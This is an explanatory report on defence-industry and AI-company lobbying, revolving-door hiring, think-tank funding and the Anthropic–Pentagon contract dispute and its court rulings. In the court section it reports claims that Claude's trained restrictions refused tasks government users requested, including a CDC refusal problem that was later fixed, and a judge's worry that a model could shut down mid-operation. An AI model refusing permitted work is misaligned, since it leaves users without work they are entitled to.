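Lobbyists bring legislators and officials information, requests and sometimes draft wording for a bill. American companies must report each quarter what they spend on lobbying and which bills they discussed, but not which side they took. Anduril (2026) reported spending $460,000 from April to June 2026. It said it had lobbied on funding for autonomous systems, the Pentagon's buying rules and both chambers' versions of the 2027 defence bills, but not what it had asked for. One of its six lobbyists was new and had worked for a senator and a Senate committee.

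The table compares recent quarters. The figures for Palantir and Lockheed Martin, the latter of which is older, come from Legis1, which tracks lobbying reports. Meta's figure comes from *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026), and those for Anthropic and OpenAI come from Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026).

| Company | Quarter | Lobbying |
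|---|---|---|
| Meta | July–September 2026 | $5.9 million |
| Lockheed Martin (in-house lobbying) | July–September 2025 | $4.14 million |
| Anthropic | July–September 2026 | $2.11 million |
| Palantir | April–June 2026 | $2.08 million |
| OpenAI | July–September 2026 | $1.53 million |
| Anduril | April–June 2026 | $0.46 million |

Most of the newcomers spend less on lobbying than Lockheed Martin, but their spending is growing faster. Dozens of AI-focused defence companies together spent more than $10 million in the first nine months of 2026, while spending by the traditional companies had levelled off, according to OpenSecrets figures in Defense Daily's *AI-Focused Defense Firms Increase Lobbying Expenditures by More Than 60 Percent*. Palantir spent about $6.9 million in the year to June 2026. Anthropic spent $3.1 million in 2025 and OpenAI nearly $3 million, according to Bloomberg Government's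 *Lobbying Spending Splurge Rockets Trump-Linked Firm to the Top*. Anthropic had passed its 2025 total by the middle of 2026, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic Surge to Record Lobbying Spending Ahead of Midterms*.

Much of this money has nothing to do with weapons. Anthropic's latest filing covers children's safety online, export controls and the electricity costs of data centres, and OpenAI's covers cybersecurity tests and antitrust law. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), from the watchdog Project On Government Oversight, notes that some AI companies favour more oversight. Truthout's *Once a Niche Topic in Federal Lobbying* reports that prime contractors mention AI in connection with particular weapons inside huge defence bills. So nobody can add up what companies spend on lobbying for AI weapons. Spending may also be rising because companies have grown and have more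 contracts to protect.

The arms industry donates less to political campaigns than its reputation suggests. Political action committees tied to 11 contractors gave about $4.7 million to campaigns and parties in roughly the first quarter of 2026, according to NOTUS's *Defense Contractors Pump Big Money Into Congressional Campaign Accounts Amid Iran War*. Military Times' *Defense contractors have donated millions to members of Congress, new report finds* (2026) acknowledges that this is a small percentage of the money going to Congress. The companies choose their recipients carefully. In the first ten days of March, the committees of Lockheed Martin and RTX each gave $5,000 to Ken Calvert, who chairs the House subcommittee that drafts the defence budget. His office said he votes according to the interests of his constituents and the country.

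AI companies and their investors put far more into the 2026 elections, tens of millions of dollars according to *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (Terpstra, 2026). In a dispute mostly about civilian AI, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports AI regulation, while investors and executives at rival companies funded a group that opposes state AI laws.

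Companies also give to causes a president cares about. Seven companies, among them Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Amazon, have together given more than $40 million to President Trump's projects and events, including a White House ballroom and his 2025 inauguration, according to Mother Jones' *Defense contractors are pouring millions Into Donald Trump's vanity projects* (2026). Lockheed won $44 billion in multiyear contracts about eight months after its ballroom donation, though it would probably have won large contracts in 2026 without giving anything. It had received $313 billion in Pentagon contracts from 2020 to 2024, or about $63 billion a year, according to Hartung and Semler's *Profits of War*.

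Mother Jones found no evidence of an explicit exchange of gifts for contracts, and Palantir denies ever discussing one. William Hartung of the Quincy Institute thinks the gifts buy access, and that a company that gives nothing hurts its chances. House and Senate Democrats want to investigate with the subpoena power they gain in January 2027. Defense Daily reports that Trump has told contractors to notify the White House of investigative requests from Congress and to work with it on them. This may make the evidence harder to get.

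### Former officials in industry

A company that hires a retired general gets someone who knows how the Pentagon buys weapons and whose calls officials will return. The prospect of such a job may matter even more, because an officer who hopes to work for a company has a reason to judge its products leniently. Researchers who count these hires can't tell how many decisions officers made with a future employer in mind.

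The Government Accountability Office reported in 2021 that, in 2019, 14 large contractors employed 1,718 people who had recently left senior or acquisition jobs at the Pentagon. It did not find that these people had done anything wrong, and its count does not cover start-ups. In 2023 Hartung and Dillon Fisher studied 32 four-star officers who had retired over the previous five years, and found that 26 had gone to work for the arms industry as directors, advisers, executives, lobbyists or investors. More had joined small and mid-sized companies than the ten largest. The sample includes nearly all the officers who retired at that rank in the period, but an adviser to a tiny company counts the same as a Lockheed executive.

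Senator Elizabeth Warren's staff counted 672 cases of former officials, officers, legislators or senior congressional staff working for the 20 largest contractors in 2022. About nine in ten were registered lobbyists. More recent filings fit that pattern. Legis1 reports that Lockheed has 16 in-house lobbyists, including former staff of the House Armed Services Committee, and that Palantir has engaged a lobbyist who used to work for the committee's senior Democrat. Contractors may benefit more from hiring former congressional staff than former generals, because staff write much of the legislation.

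### Executives and advisers inside government

People also move from industry into the military. In June 2025 the Army Reserve swore in four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in a new unit called Detachment 201. They were Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI, and Bob McGrew, a former OpenAI research chief who was advising the start-up Thinking Machines Lab. They kept their jobs and agreed to serve about 120 hours a year, advising the Army on technology and on how to recruit people who understand it.

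Three days after the ceremony, the Pentagon announced an agreement with OpenAI worth up to $200 million. Officials must have negotiated it before Weil joined the Army, although the timing looks bad. The Army said the four would have no part in decisions about their employers' contracts.

That safeguard covers only the most obvious conflict. Suppose an executive advises the Army to organise its data around one commercial platform instead of building its own. He has not worked on any contract, and he may sincerely believe the advice, but his company is one of the few that could win the work. The Army does benefit from his expertise, because it employs few people who have built a large AI system, and someone who has could warn it about a weak test that a career officer would accept.

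The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence posed the same problem on a larger scale. Congress created this 15-member panel in 2018 to advise it and the president. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it. The other members included Oracle's chief executive, the head of Amazon's cloud business, and senior researchers from Microsoft and Google. The commission met largely in private until a privacy group sued and a judge ruled in 2020 that it had to open its meetings.

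In its final report in March 2021, the commission warned that China could overtake the United States in AI within a decade. It wanted non-defence federal spending on AI research to reach $32 billion a year by 2026, and opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons. It also urged the government to state clearly that only people may authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and asked for more money for testing. Congress wrote many of the commission's organisational proposals into law, but research spending fell far short of $32 billion.

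CNBC reported in 2022 that Schmidt had invested directly in several AI start-ups while he chaired the commission, and that funds he backed had invested in dozens more. It found no sign that he had broken any rule. He also chaired the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Board, which drafted principles for military AI, and in 2023 he founded a military drone company. In an opinion article for Common Dreams, Hartung argues from this record that people who profit from military AI should not write its rules. Hartung shows convincingly that Schmidt's interests overlapped with his advice. Whether disinterested experts would have given different advice is unknown, and many people with no shares in AI companies also worried about China.

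### Think tanks and universities

Legislators and journalists rely on think tanks for expert opinion, and arms companies help fund some of them. Hartung writes in Common Dreams that the big contractors give think tanks tens of millions of dollars a year. His own institute's database, published in January 2025, has a lower figure of at least $34.7 million over five years, or about $7 million a year, from Pentagon contractors to the 50 leading foreign policy think tanks. The true sum is higher, since more than a third of the 50 disclosed no donors.

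Funders rarely need to dictate conclusions to influence research. Kjølv Egeland and Benoît Pelopidas interviewed nuclear policy analysts for a 2022 study and found that some censored themselves to avoid upsetting funders. Interviews cannot show how common self-censorship is, but they suggest that looking for altered reports would miss much of the funders' influence.

The people who give advice can matter as much as the money spent on lobbying. The Ronald Reagan Institute's *2026 NSIB Report Card* (2026) grades the state of American defence innovation. Its advisory board includes a Palantir counsellor who was once general counsel of the Senate Armed Services Committee, and a partner at the venture firm Shield Capital who used to run the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit. The institute discloses these affiliations, but a legislator who hears only the grades can't take them into account.

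Carnegie Mellon University gets 42 percent of its research funding from the Pentagon, according to *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (Widder, Gururaja and Suchman, 2024). Widder and colleagues searched 7,187 Pentagon funding documents from 2007 to 2023 and read selected ones closely. Many calls for "basic research", which is supposed to have no application in mind, named military applications. An Army call for work on laser sensing, for instance, mentioned support for artillery targeting. The paper also describes a recurring pattern in which officials praise recent progress, then name a remaining problem to justify the next round of funding.

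They studied what officials asked for, not what researchers did with the grants, and a professor may mention artillery in a proposal and then study lasers. Technology companies also fund researchers. In 2021 Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla found that, among computer scientists at four leading universities whose funding they could trace, more than half had taken money from large technology companies. Governments and courts need independent experts to judge whether an AI weapon is safe, but many of the people best able to do so have taken money from buyers or sellers of such systems.

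### The missile gap and claims about China

The best-documented case of an inflated threat is the "missile gap" of 1957 to 1961. The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched the satellite Sputnik that October. American analysts did not know how many such missiles it was building, so they estimated how many it could build if it tried hard. An official estimate in 1958 allowed for 500 in the early 1960s. Politicians and journalists then repeated such figures as forecasts. The columnist Joseph Alsop wrote that by 1961 the Soviet Union would have 1,000 missiles to America's 70.

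Several parties gained from high estimates of Soviet missile numbers. The Air Force, which wanted more missiles and bombers, produced the highest estimates. Senator Stuart Symington, a former Air Force secretary, got alarming figures from his former aide Thomas Lanphier, by then an executive at Convair, which made the Atlas missile. John F. Kennedy used the missile gap against the Republicans in the 1960 campaign. Nikita Khrushchev also gained, because his boasts about missile production made the Soviet Union look stronger than it was.

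Eisenhower doubted the missile gap, partly because of photographs from secret U-2 flights, but he could not publish them. Army and Navy analysts also argued for lower numbers, though their services had an interest in doubting the Air Force's claims because they competed with it for money. American spy satellites began returning photographs in August 1960. By September 1961 the official estimate had fallen to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers. Later evidence suggests that about four were operational, at a time when the United States had several dozen.

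The correction came too late to stop the build-up. By then companies had contracts and legislators had jobs in their districts. The Kennedy administration went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles, fewer than many Air Force generals wanted but far more than it needed to match the Soviet force of 1961. The episode shows that people who stand to gain can make a real uncertainty look like bad news for years. It does not prove that the arms industry invented the threat, because honest uncertainty and Soviet boasting could have produced a scare without Convair's help.

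Some claims about China resemble this. In October 2021 Nicolas Chaillan, who had just resigned as the Air Force's first chief software officer, told the Financial Times that the US had already lost the AI contest with China. He later founded a company that sells AI software to the government. Hartung accuses Christian Brose, an Anduril executive whose book argued for automated warfare, of exaggerating China's military capabilities. All three men may be sincere, and Hartung has his own commitments as a longtime critic of military spending.

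A "lead in AI" is also vaguer than a number of missiles. China leads in making cheap drones, and Common Dreams, citing a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that Ukrainian forces bought Chinese drones after finding some American models expensive and unreliable. This is little evidence of whose targeting software works better. Satellites could settle the question of the missile gap because launchers are large and stay in one place, but photographs can't show how well a drone picks its targets. An estimate of Chinese military AI that is too high or too low could therefore last longer than the missile gap did.

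### Does access change decisions?

The clearest evidence that donors get better access to Congress comes from an experiment that Joshua Kalla and David Broockman published in 2016. A campaign group asked 191 congressional offices for meetings. It told some offices, chosen at random, that the attendees were campaign donors, and told the rest only that the attendees were constituents. Legislators and senior staff were three to four times as likely to attend when they expected donors.

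Evidence that money changes votes is weaker. Stephen Ansolabehere and two colleagues reviewed about 40 studies in 2003 and found that most showed no clear effect of donations on how legislators voted. But votes may be a poor measure of influence, because a company that wants a drone programme funded gains more from one line in a committee's draft than from a speech or a vote on the whole bill.

Jordi Blanes i Vidal and colleagues found in 2012 that lobbyists who had once worked for a senator lost about 24 percent of their revenue when that senator left office. Their expertise had not changed overnight, so clients had evidently been paying for the relationship. This does not prove that such relationships work, because clients can overpay for something that doesn't.

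In the study closest to defence contracting, Eitan Goldman, Jörg Rocholl and Jongil So compared companies whose directors had ties to one party or the other. After Republicans won both chambers of Congress in 1994, companies with Republican ties won more government contracts and those with Democratic ties won fewer. Because the companies did not control the election result, political connections are the most likely reason for the difference, though the new majority may also have preferred what Republican-connected companies sold.

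These findings support the claim that well-connected companies influence who gets a contract, but they do not show that the government bought more weapons in total or tested them less. If Anduril's lobbyists win an order that would otherwise have gone to a rival with a similar drone, the public faces much the same risk. No published study appears to have isolated the effect of lobbying on the number or safety of AI weapons. Researchers would need records of who met whom before officials changed a test requirement or a budget line, and most of those records are secret.

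### Proposed limits and the loss of expertise

Reformers want to slow the revolving door with longer cooling-off periods, during which former officials may not lobby. Under limits that Senator John McCain introduced in 2017, the most senior officers and officials may not lobby the Pentagon for two years after leaving, or help others do so behind the scenes. For one- and two-star officers, the ban lasts one year. The limits do not stop anyone from taking a job in industry. POGO has proposed lengthening the two-year ban to four years. Senator Warren's Department of Defense Ethics and Anti-Corruption Act, which she first introduced in 2019, would bar large contractors from hiring senior Pentagon officials for four years after they leave.

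The Pentagon wants to loosen the limits on lobbying by former officials. In 2026 it asked Congress to apply the two-year limit only to the office or agency where a person used to work, and to allow behind-the-scenes help, according to Responsible Statecraft's *DoD wants to water down curbs to let ex-officials lobby more*. Daily Caller News Foundation's *Pentagon Wants To Make Military-Industrial Complex’s Revolving Door Spin Even Faster* reports that the proposal would also drop the one-year limit for one- and two-star officers. Both armed services committees rejected an attempt to weaken the limits in 2020, according to POGO's *Defense Policy Bill Should Enhance Accountability and Reduce Costs*.

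The Pentagon argues that the current limits cut it off from former officials' expertise and could hurt recruitment. The recruitment argument looks weak for generals, since all 32 officers in Hartung and Fisher's study retired after McCain's limits took effect and 26 still found work in industry. American lobbying law also exempts written answers to an official's request for specific information, so the Pentagon can still consult former officials in writing.

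The argument is much stronger when applied to AI specialists and a four-year hiring ban. A 30-year-old engineer might spend two years testing weapons for the government before returning to a company that pays several times as much. If no large contractor could hire her until she was 36, she might never take the government job, and the Pentagon would be worse at catching dangerous faults. Congress could avoid much of this loss by applying the long ban only to people who chose suppliers or managed their contracts, and keeping testers under the shorter one. But a tester who hopes to work for the company whose drone she is testing also has a conflict of interest, so she would at least need to be kept from testing that company's products.

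Studies outside defence have mixed findings on how serious this conflict is. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. But Ed deHaan and colleagues found that lawyers at the US financial regulator pursued cases harder if they later joined law firms that defend clients in such cases, perhaps because it showed employers their skill. How strict a weapons tester is may depend on whether industry hires people who find faults or people who overlook them.

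The government loses less expertise when it limits share ownership, since an official can sell shares and keep the job. Warren's bill would stop senior Pentagon officials from owning shares in major contractors, and POGO supported a House provision to stop certain officials from trading defence stocks. A rule limited to well-known listed companies would miss stakes in venture funds and private start-ups, which now matter a great deal for AI weapons. An amendment text published by the House Rules Committee (2026) is meant to close that gap by forbidding officials to hide conflicts behind investment vehicles or layers of subcontractors.

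POGO supports bills on "special government employees", a legal category for temporary staff and advisers that can include executives who serve part-time. One would limit how long they can serve and list them in a public database. Another would stop those who work for large contractors from communicating with agencies that buy from their employers. The second bill would probably prevent a Palantir executive in Detachment 201 from advising the Army, because the detachment's members serve so few days that the law likely treats them as special government employees. The Army could still consult academics, retired engineers or executives from companies that do not sell to it, though fewer of them have worked on the newest models.

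If think tanks disclosed their funding, the government could still draw on their expertise. Witnesses before House committees already have to declare federal grants and money from foreign governments related to their testimony. The House could add money from arms and AI companies to that list. Readers and legislators would still have to judge a think tank's arguments, and some might dismiss good work because of who paid for it.

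## How competition for contracts wears down AI companies' own limits

Some companies that sell AI to the military have limited how it may be used, in published policies or in contracts. Such limits are hard to keep when the military can get a similar product elsewhere, because the company loses the sale and the military gets what it wanted anyway. Google and OpenAI have dropped limits in recent years. Anthropic kept two, and in 2026 the Pentagon ordered the armed forces to stop using its products.

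### Why one refusal changes little

In a hypothetical case, a company could earn $50 million by letting the military use its model in an autonomous weapon. Its managers think this is dangerous and would give up $100 million to prevent it. If the company were the only supplier, they would refuse. But if the military can buy a similar model from a rival, refusing costs the company $50 million and the military can still build the weapon.

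The managers' best choice depends on what their rivals will do. With these figures, refusing is worthwhile only if it has more than a 50 percent chance of stopping the use. Suppose each rival has an 80 percent chance of refusing, independently of the others. With three rivals, the chance that all of them refuse is 51 percent, so the managers narrowly decide to refuse. With seven rivals it is 21 percent, so they sell. If the managers of all eight companies reason this way, the military gets its autonomous weapon even though all of them would have given up the contract to prevent it.

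Real companies have other reasons to refuse. Managers may not want to support a use they think is wrong, even if another company will, and a public stand can attract employees and customers. Rival models are also imperfect substitutes, so a refusal may delay the military or leave it with a worse product. That doesn't always improve safety, since a less reliable model could make a weapon more dangerous.

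### Google's pledge

Google's employees found out in early 2018 that the company was working on the Pentagon's Project Maven. Thousands of them signed a letter saying Google should not be in the business of war, and about a dozen resigned. In June the company announced it would let the contract expire the following year. It then published AI principles that ruled out building AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms.

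The protest succeeded partly because Google had little to lose. It had told employees that the contract was worth about $9 million, although leaked emails suggested that executives hoped for far more later. But the Pentagon lost little, because Palantir and others took over the work.

Later that year Google withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. It said it could not be sure the work would fit its principles, and also that it lacked some of the required government certifications. Amazon and Microsoft stayed in. When Microsoft employees objected in 2019 to a contract for Army headsets, chief executive Satya Nadella answered that the company would not withhold technology from institutions that democracies had elected to protect their freedoms.

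Google dropped its pledge on weapons and surveillance in February 2025. In the announcement, senior executives Demis Hassabis and James Manyika cited a global competition for leadership in AI and said democracies should lead. Within months, the company had one of the Pentagon's new AI agreements.

This sequence fits the example but does not prove that competition for contracts caused Google's reversal. Seven years had passed, Russia had invaded Ukraine, and the executives cited rivalry between countries, not between suppliers. They may have been sincere, but a company that wanted military business would also have had good reason to give the same explanation.

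### OpenAI and the contracts of 2025

OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses until January 2024, when the company replaced the ban with a narrower one on using its products to develop weapons or harm people. Later that year Meta opened its Llama models to American national security agencies, although its licence terms barred military use by others. In December OpenAI announced a partnership with Anduril to improve defences against drones. By the summer of 2025 the Pentagon could choose among several leading AI companies that had been unwilling, or at least not ready, to work with it a few years before.

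The Pentagon signed contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Journalists learned little about the terms until a lawsuit forced the government to release more than 400 pages of contract papers, many of them heavily redacted. Biddle (2026) reports in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* that the companies agreed to build prototypes for uses including "warfighting", automated decision-making, logistics and intelligence. All four contracts also provide for the companies and the military to share information with each other.

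Sophia Goodfriend, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, told Biddle that the terms have engineers working "in lockstep" with the department on systems for surveillance, targeting and killing. The papers do describe a much closer relationship than an ordinary software sale. But the purposes they list are broad, and a company whose contract allows work on targeting may not have done any.

Working this closely with the military could strengthen or weaken a company's limits. Engineers who work beside officers can tell them that a model is unfit for a task, which may persuade an officer more than a contract clause would. But a company that has put a year of work into the prototypes has more to lose by walking away. And because the Pentagon was funding four suppliers at once, no single company could prevent a use by refusing it.

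### The demand for any lawful use

On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy for the Pentagon. It set up seven "pace-setting projects", including one to find new ways to use AI in combat and another to use AI agents to plan and manage battles. Hegseth called for the military to have the newest models within 30 days of their public release. He argued that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment, in which AI does not reliably do what people intend.

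A subsection titled "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism" required every Pentagon contract for AI services to include an "any lawful use" term, which lets the military use a supplier's AI for any purpose the law allows. A company with stricter limits than its rivals had previously risked losing a sale to them, but under this requirement its limits would disqualify it, however good its model was.

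The term is only as strict as the law, and American law contains little that is specific to autonomous weapons. The main rule, Directive 3000.09, is a Pentagon policy that the Pentagon itself can rewrite.

### The break with Anthropic

Most of what outsiders know about the dispute comes from emails and statements that the two sides filed in court. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California summarised them in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

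American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The company's terms for military customers were looser than its commercial ones and permitted foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. They prohibited two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were only contractual, because Anthropic could neither see how the Pentagon used its model nor block a use. The Pentagon had given the company a Top Secret facility clearance while these limits were in place.

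In autumn 2025, while the Pentagon and Anthropic were discussing adding Claude to the GenAI.mil site, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in emails to Under Secretary Emil Michael that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. He also argued that AI makes forms of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

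Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. According to Anthropic's undisputed account, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said the Pentagon had "many other vendors" who had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it didn't, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might compromise military systems, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is a danger to the military and the second that it is essential.

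Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and other agencies that depended on it. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial dealings with the company. Formal notices followed on March 4. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei new contract wording and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

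OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified networks within hours of the break. It said its terms also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons. But it had accepted use for all lawful purposes. Its limit on autonomous weapons applied only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy required human control, so the Pentagon could loosen that limit by changing its policy. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei, whose company competes with OpenAI, called OpenAI's protections "safety theater".

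In May the Pentagon reached agreements with seven other companies. Hegseth had been right that he had alternatives, at least formally, but the National Security Agency kept using Claude.

### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon had used two laws against Anthropic, so the company sued in two courts. Lin suspended the government's actions in March and ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim on August 27. On September 25, a D.C. Circuit panel upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

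| Question | California court | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| Which law did the Pentagon use? | Section 3252, on sabotage or subversion by an "adversary" | Section 4713, on sabotage or manipulation by "any person" |
| Does the law require hostile intent? | Yes | No |
| Why did the Pentagon act? | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Should Anthropic have had a hearing first? | Yes | No, a later one was enough |

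The rulings are compatible on the first two questions, because the laws use different words, but they conflict on why the Pentagon acted. Lin found that the Pentagon had accepted the same restrictions for two years without calling them a security risk, then punished Anthropic a day after Amodei publicly criticised the Pentagon. The D.C. Circuit majority replied that the Pentagon had kept doing business with Anthropic through years of advocacy on AI safety, and excluded it only after the negotiations failed. Both accounts fit the order of events, since the refusal and the criticism came at about the same time. Trump's and Hegseth's posts about "nut jobs" and "arrogance" support Lin's reading. Michael's memo justifying the designation supports both, since he complains in it about the contract terms as well as the company's conduct in the press.

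The judges also disagreed about the danger. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, noted that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, which had stopped it from doing tasks government users requested. According to Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), he described the "deeply sobering prospect" of an overly constrained model shutting down and causing a military operation to fail. Anthropic and the Pentagon had also disagreed about whether the contract covered Claude's use in an overseas operation, which left the Pentagon unsure whether the model would perform.

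Lin gave such incidents much less weight. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had trouble with refused prompts, but the agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. Amodei had told the Pentagon that he had no objection to the overseas use. Lin also found it undisputed that Anthropic could not alter or shut down a model once the military had installed it, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

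Katsas's worry is still reasonable in principle, because tests before installation may miss a refusal that occurs only in an unusual combat situation. But an any-lawful-use clause does not remove this risk, since a company can sign it and still deliver a model that refuses. The risk also applies to every company that trains its models to refuse harmful requests, so it is a better reason to test models thoroughly than to exclude a single supplier.

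Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over the meaning of "manipulate" in the statute, which covers the risk that someone may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a system. The majority held that "manipulate" needs no bad motive, so training restrictions into a model counts. Henderson thought the word took its meaning from the hostile acts listed before it. According to The National Law Review, she warned that the majority's reading would let the government blacklist any contractor that enforces a restriction officials dislike, even a lawful one applied in good faith.

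Lawyers for other contractors have raised troubling examples of how far the ruling could reach. An analysis in The National Law Review suggests that a software company could now be a supply chain risk because it can cut off customers who don't pay. In *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether the same could happen to a logistics company that refuses to send staff into a war zone without enough protection. These firms advise businesses hurt by the ruling, and no court has yet applied it so broadly.

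For now, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work (Associated Press, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Courts rarely grant such requests, but Morse expects this one to succeed because the full court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

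The designation makes refusing more expensive for other suppliers. In the invented example, refusing cost the company a $50 million sale. If refusing also cost it $200 million in business with other contractors, its managers would give in even if they were certain that refusing would prevent the use, because preventing it is worth only $100 million to them. According to an essay in Lawfare, the government meant to intimidate the other frontier AI companies in this way. Nobody has shown that the designation changed another company's terms, and OpenAI had struck its deal before the formal notices went out.

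Anthropic has also stayed in business after its refusal. It told Lin's court that the full set of restrictions could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", but the D.C. Circuit majority noted that the company's valuation had reportedly passed $900 billion since the exclusion. Most of its customers are outside the military. A start-up that sells only to the Pentagon could not survive the same refusal.

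### Who should set the limits?

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power" over military operations. A serious argument for his position is that voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, made this argument in the only outside brief that supported the government in the D.C. case. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, the institute says that decisions about the conduct of war must stay with accountable officials, and that a supplier that can withhold vital technology or set conditions on its use creates a risk even if it intends no sabotage.

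The government's argument applies whether or not a particular company's limits are wise. Another supplier might forbid using its model to defend Taiwan because the supplier has factories in China. A commander using software from six companies might have to remember six sets of rules during a battle. A company's ethical views can change when its owners do, and its commercial interests may influence which uses it finds objectionable.

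Anthropic's defenders can answer that a contract term is not a veto when the buyer can go elsewhere. Lin herself wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose its supplier. Manufacturers also routinely tell customers what a product cannot safely do, and air forces do not usually treat an aircraft's maximum load as interference in strategy. And "any lawful use" leaves the limits to officials who both want the use and interpret the law, often in secret.

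The aircraft comparison works better for one of Anthropic's limits than for the other. Anthropic has relevant technical knowledge about whether Claude can reliably tell a soldier from a civilian, though the Pentagon can run its own tests. AI engineers have no special authority on how much the government may watch its citizens, which is a political question, but a company does not need authority over policy to decline a sale. The stronger objection to relying on companies is that each company's limits bind only that company.

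Anthropic's two limits were also narrow. They did not cover decision-support systems like the one American planners used in Iran, so the military could have kept using such systems even if every supplier had adopted the same limits.

Congress could have settled much of the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, but Duffy's *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* describes it as largely absent. Without legislation, the two sides were negotiating a question of public policy as a term of a software contract.

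### Employee refusal

Employees have more influence when a company cannot easily replace them. In 2018 Google needed AI researchers, who were scarce and could leave for a rival that did no military work. Researchers have fewer such rivals to join now that most of the leading AI companies sell to the Pentagon. Companies have also become less tolerant of protest. In April 2024 Google fired about 50 employees after protests against its cloud contract with the Israeli government.

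Employees of rival companies can protest together. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. case, in their personal capacities, even though their employers stood to gain from Anthropic's exclusion. If enough specialists at every company refused the same kind of work, the Pentagon could not get it done by changing suppliers. But the brief did not stop either employer from selling to the Pentagon, and signing a brief is much easier than giving up a job. American labour law mainly protects joint action over pay and working conditions, so employees who refuse to work on a product because of how a customer will use it may have little protection.

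### Common limits and competition law

Companies could avoid undercutting one another by agreeing on the same limits. In the example, a binding agreement among all eight would let each refuse without losing the sale to another. But American competition law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a joint refusal to sell to a customer can count as an illegal boycott.

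Good intentions are a poor defence in an antitrust case. In 1978 a society of professional engineers told the Supreme Court that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public, because engineers who competed on price would do cheap and dangerous work. The Court rejected this argument, holding that Congress had already chosen competition. AI companies that agreed with each other to refuse autonomous weapons work would be making a similar argument. They could say they were not trying to raise prices, but they would be taking a large legal risk.

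Companies have safer ways to cooperate. Each can decide independently to copy a limit that another has published. They are also generally allowed to lobby together for a law that binds them all. Congress could also exempt agreements on narrowly defined safety limits from competition law. The Defense Production Act already gives some protection to voluntary agreements that the government sponsors, but the Pentagon demands that companies allow any lawful use of their AI, so it is unlikely to sponsor an agreement that restricts its choices.

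An exemption would have drawbacks too. Companies that are allowed to discuss which military work to refuse might also discuss prices, and established firms could write limits that only they can afford to meet. One company outside the agreement could take all the business. The military could also use models that anyone can download and run on their own computers, where the developer cannot see what users do.

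### Protecting a supplier's terms

Congress could instead make it safer for a company to refuse alone. It could amend Section 4713 to adopt Henderson's reading, so that an openly stated restriction would not make a supplier a security risk without evidence of sabotage or deception. The Pentagon could still buy from other suppliers.

Such protection would remove the extra $200 million penalty in the example but not the loss of the $50 million sale. A company with seven willing rivals would still have a strong reason to give in. The protection would mostly help companies like Anthropic that are willing to lose military business but cannot afford to lose their other customers.

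The government's best objection is that a restriction imposed in good faith can cause the same failure in combat as a malicious one. An amendment could address this by letting the Pentagon exclude a product from particular systems when tests show that its restrictions interfere with the task. Katsas's majority accepted that the Pentagon could make a "clean break" to avoid the delay and cost of reviewing Claude's uses system by system. Despite the delay, such a review would base the exclusion on a fault in the product instead of a disagreement with its maker.

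### Limits set by Congress

A law that restricts what the military may do with AI would apply no matter which company supplied it, so no company could win a contract by accepting a forbidden use or lose one by objecting to it. Elected legislators would set the limit, which answers the complaint that private companies can veto military uses. A contract that allows any lawful use would include the limit automatically, because a use that Congress banned would not be lawful.

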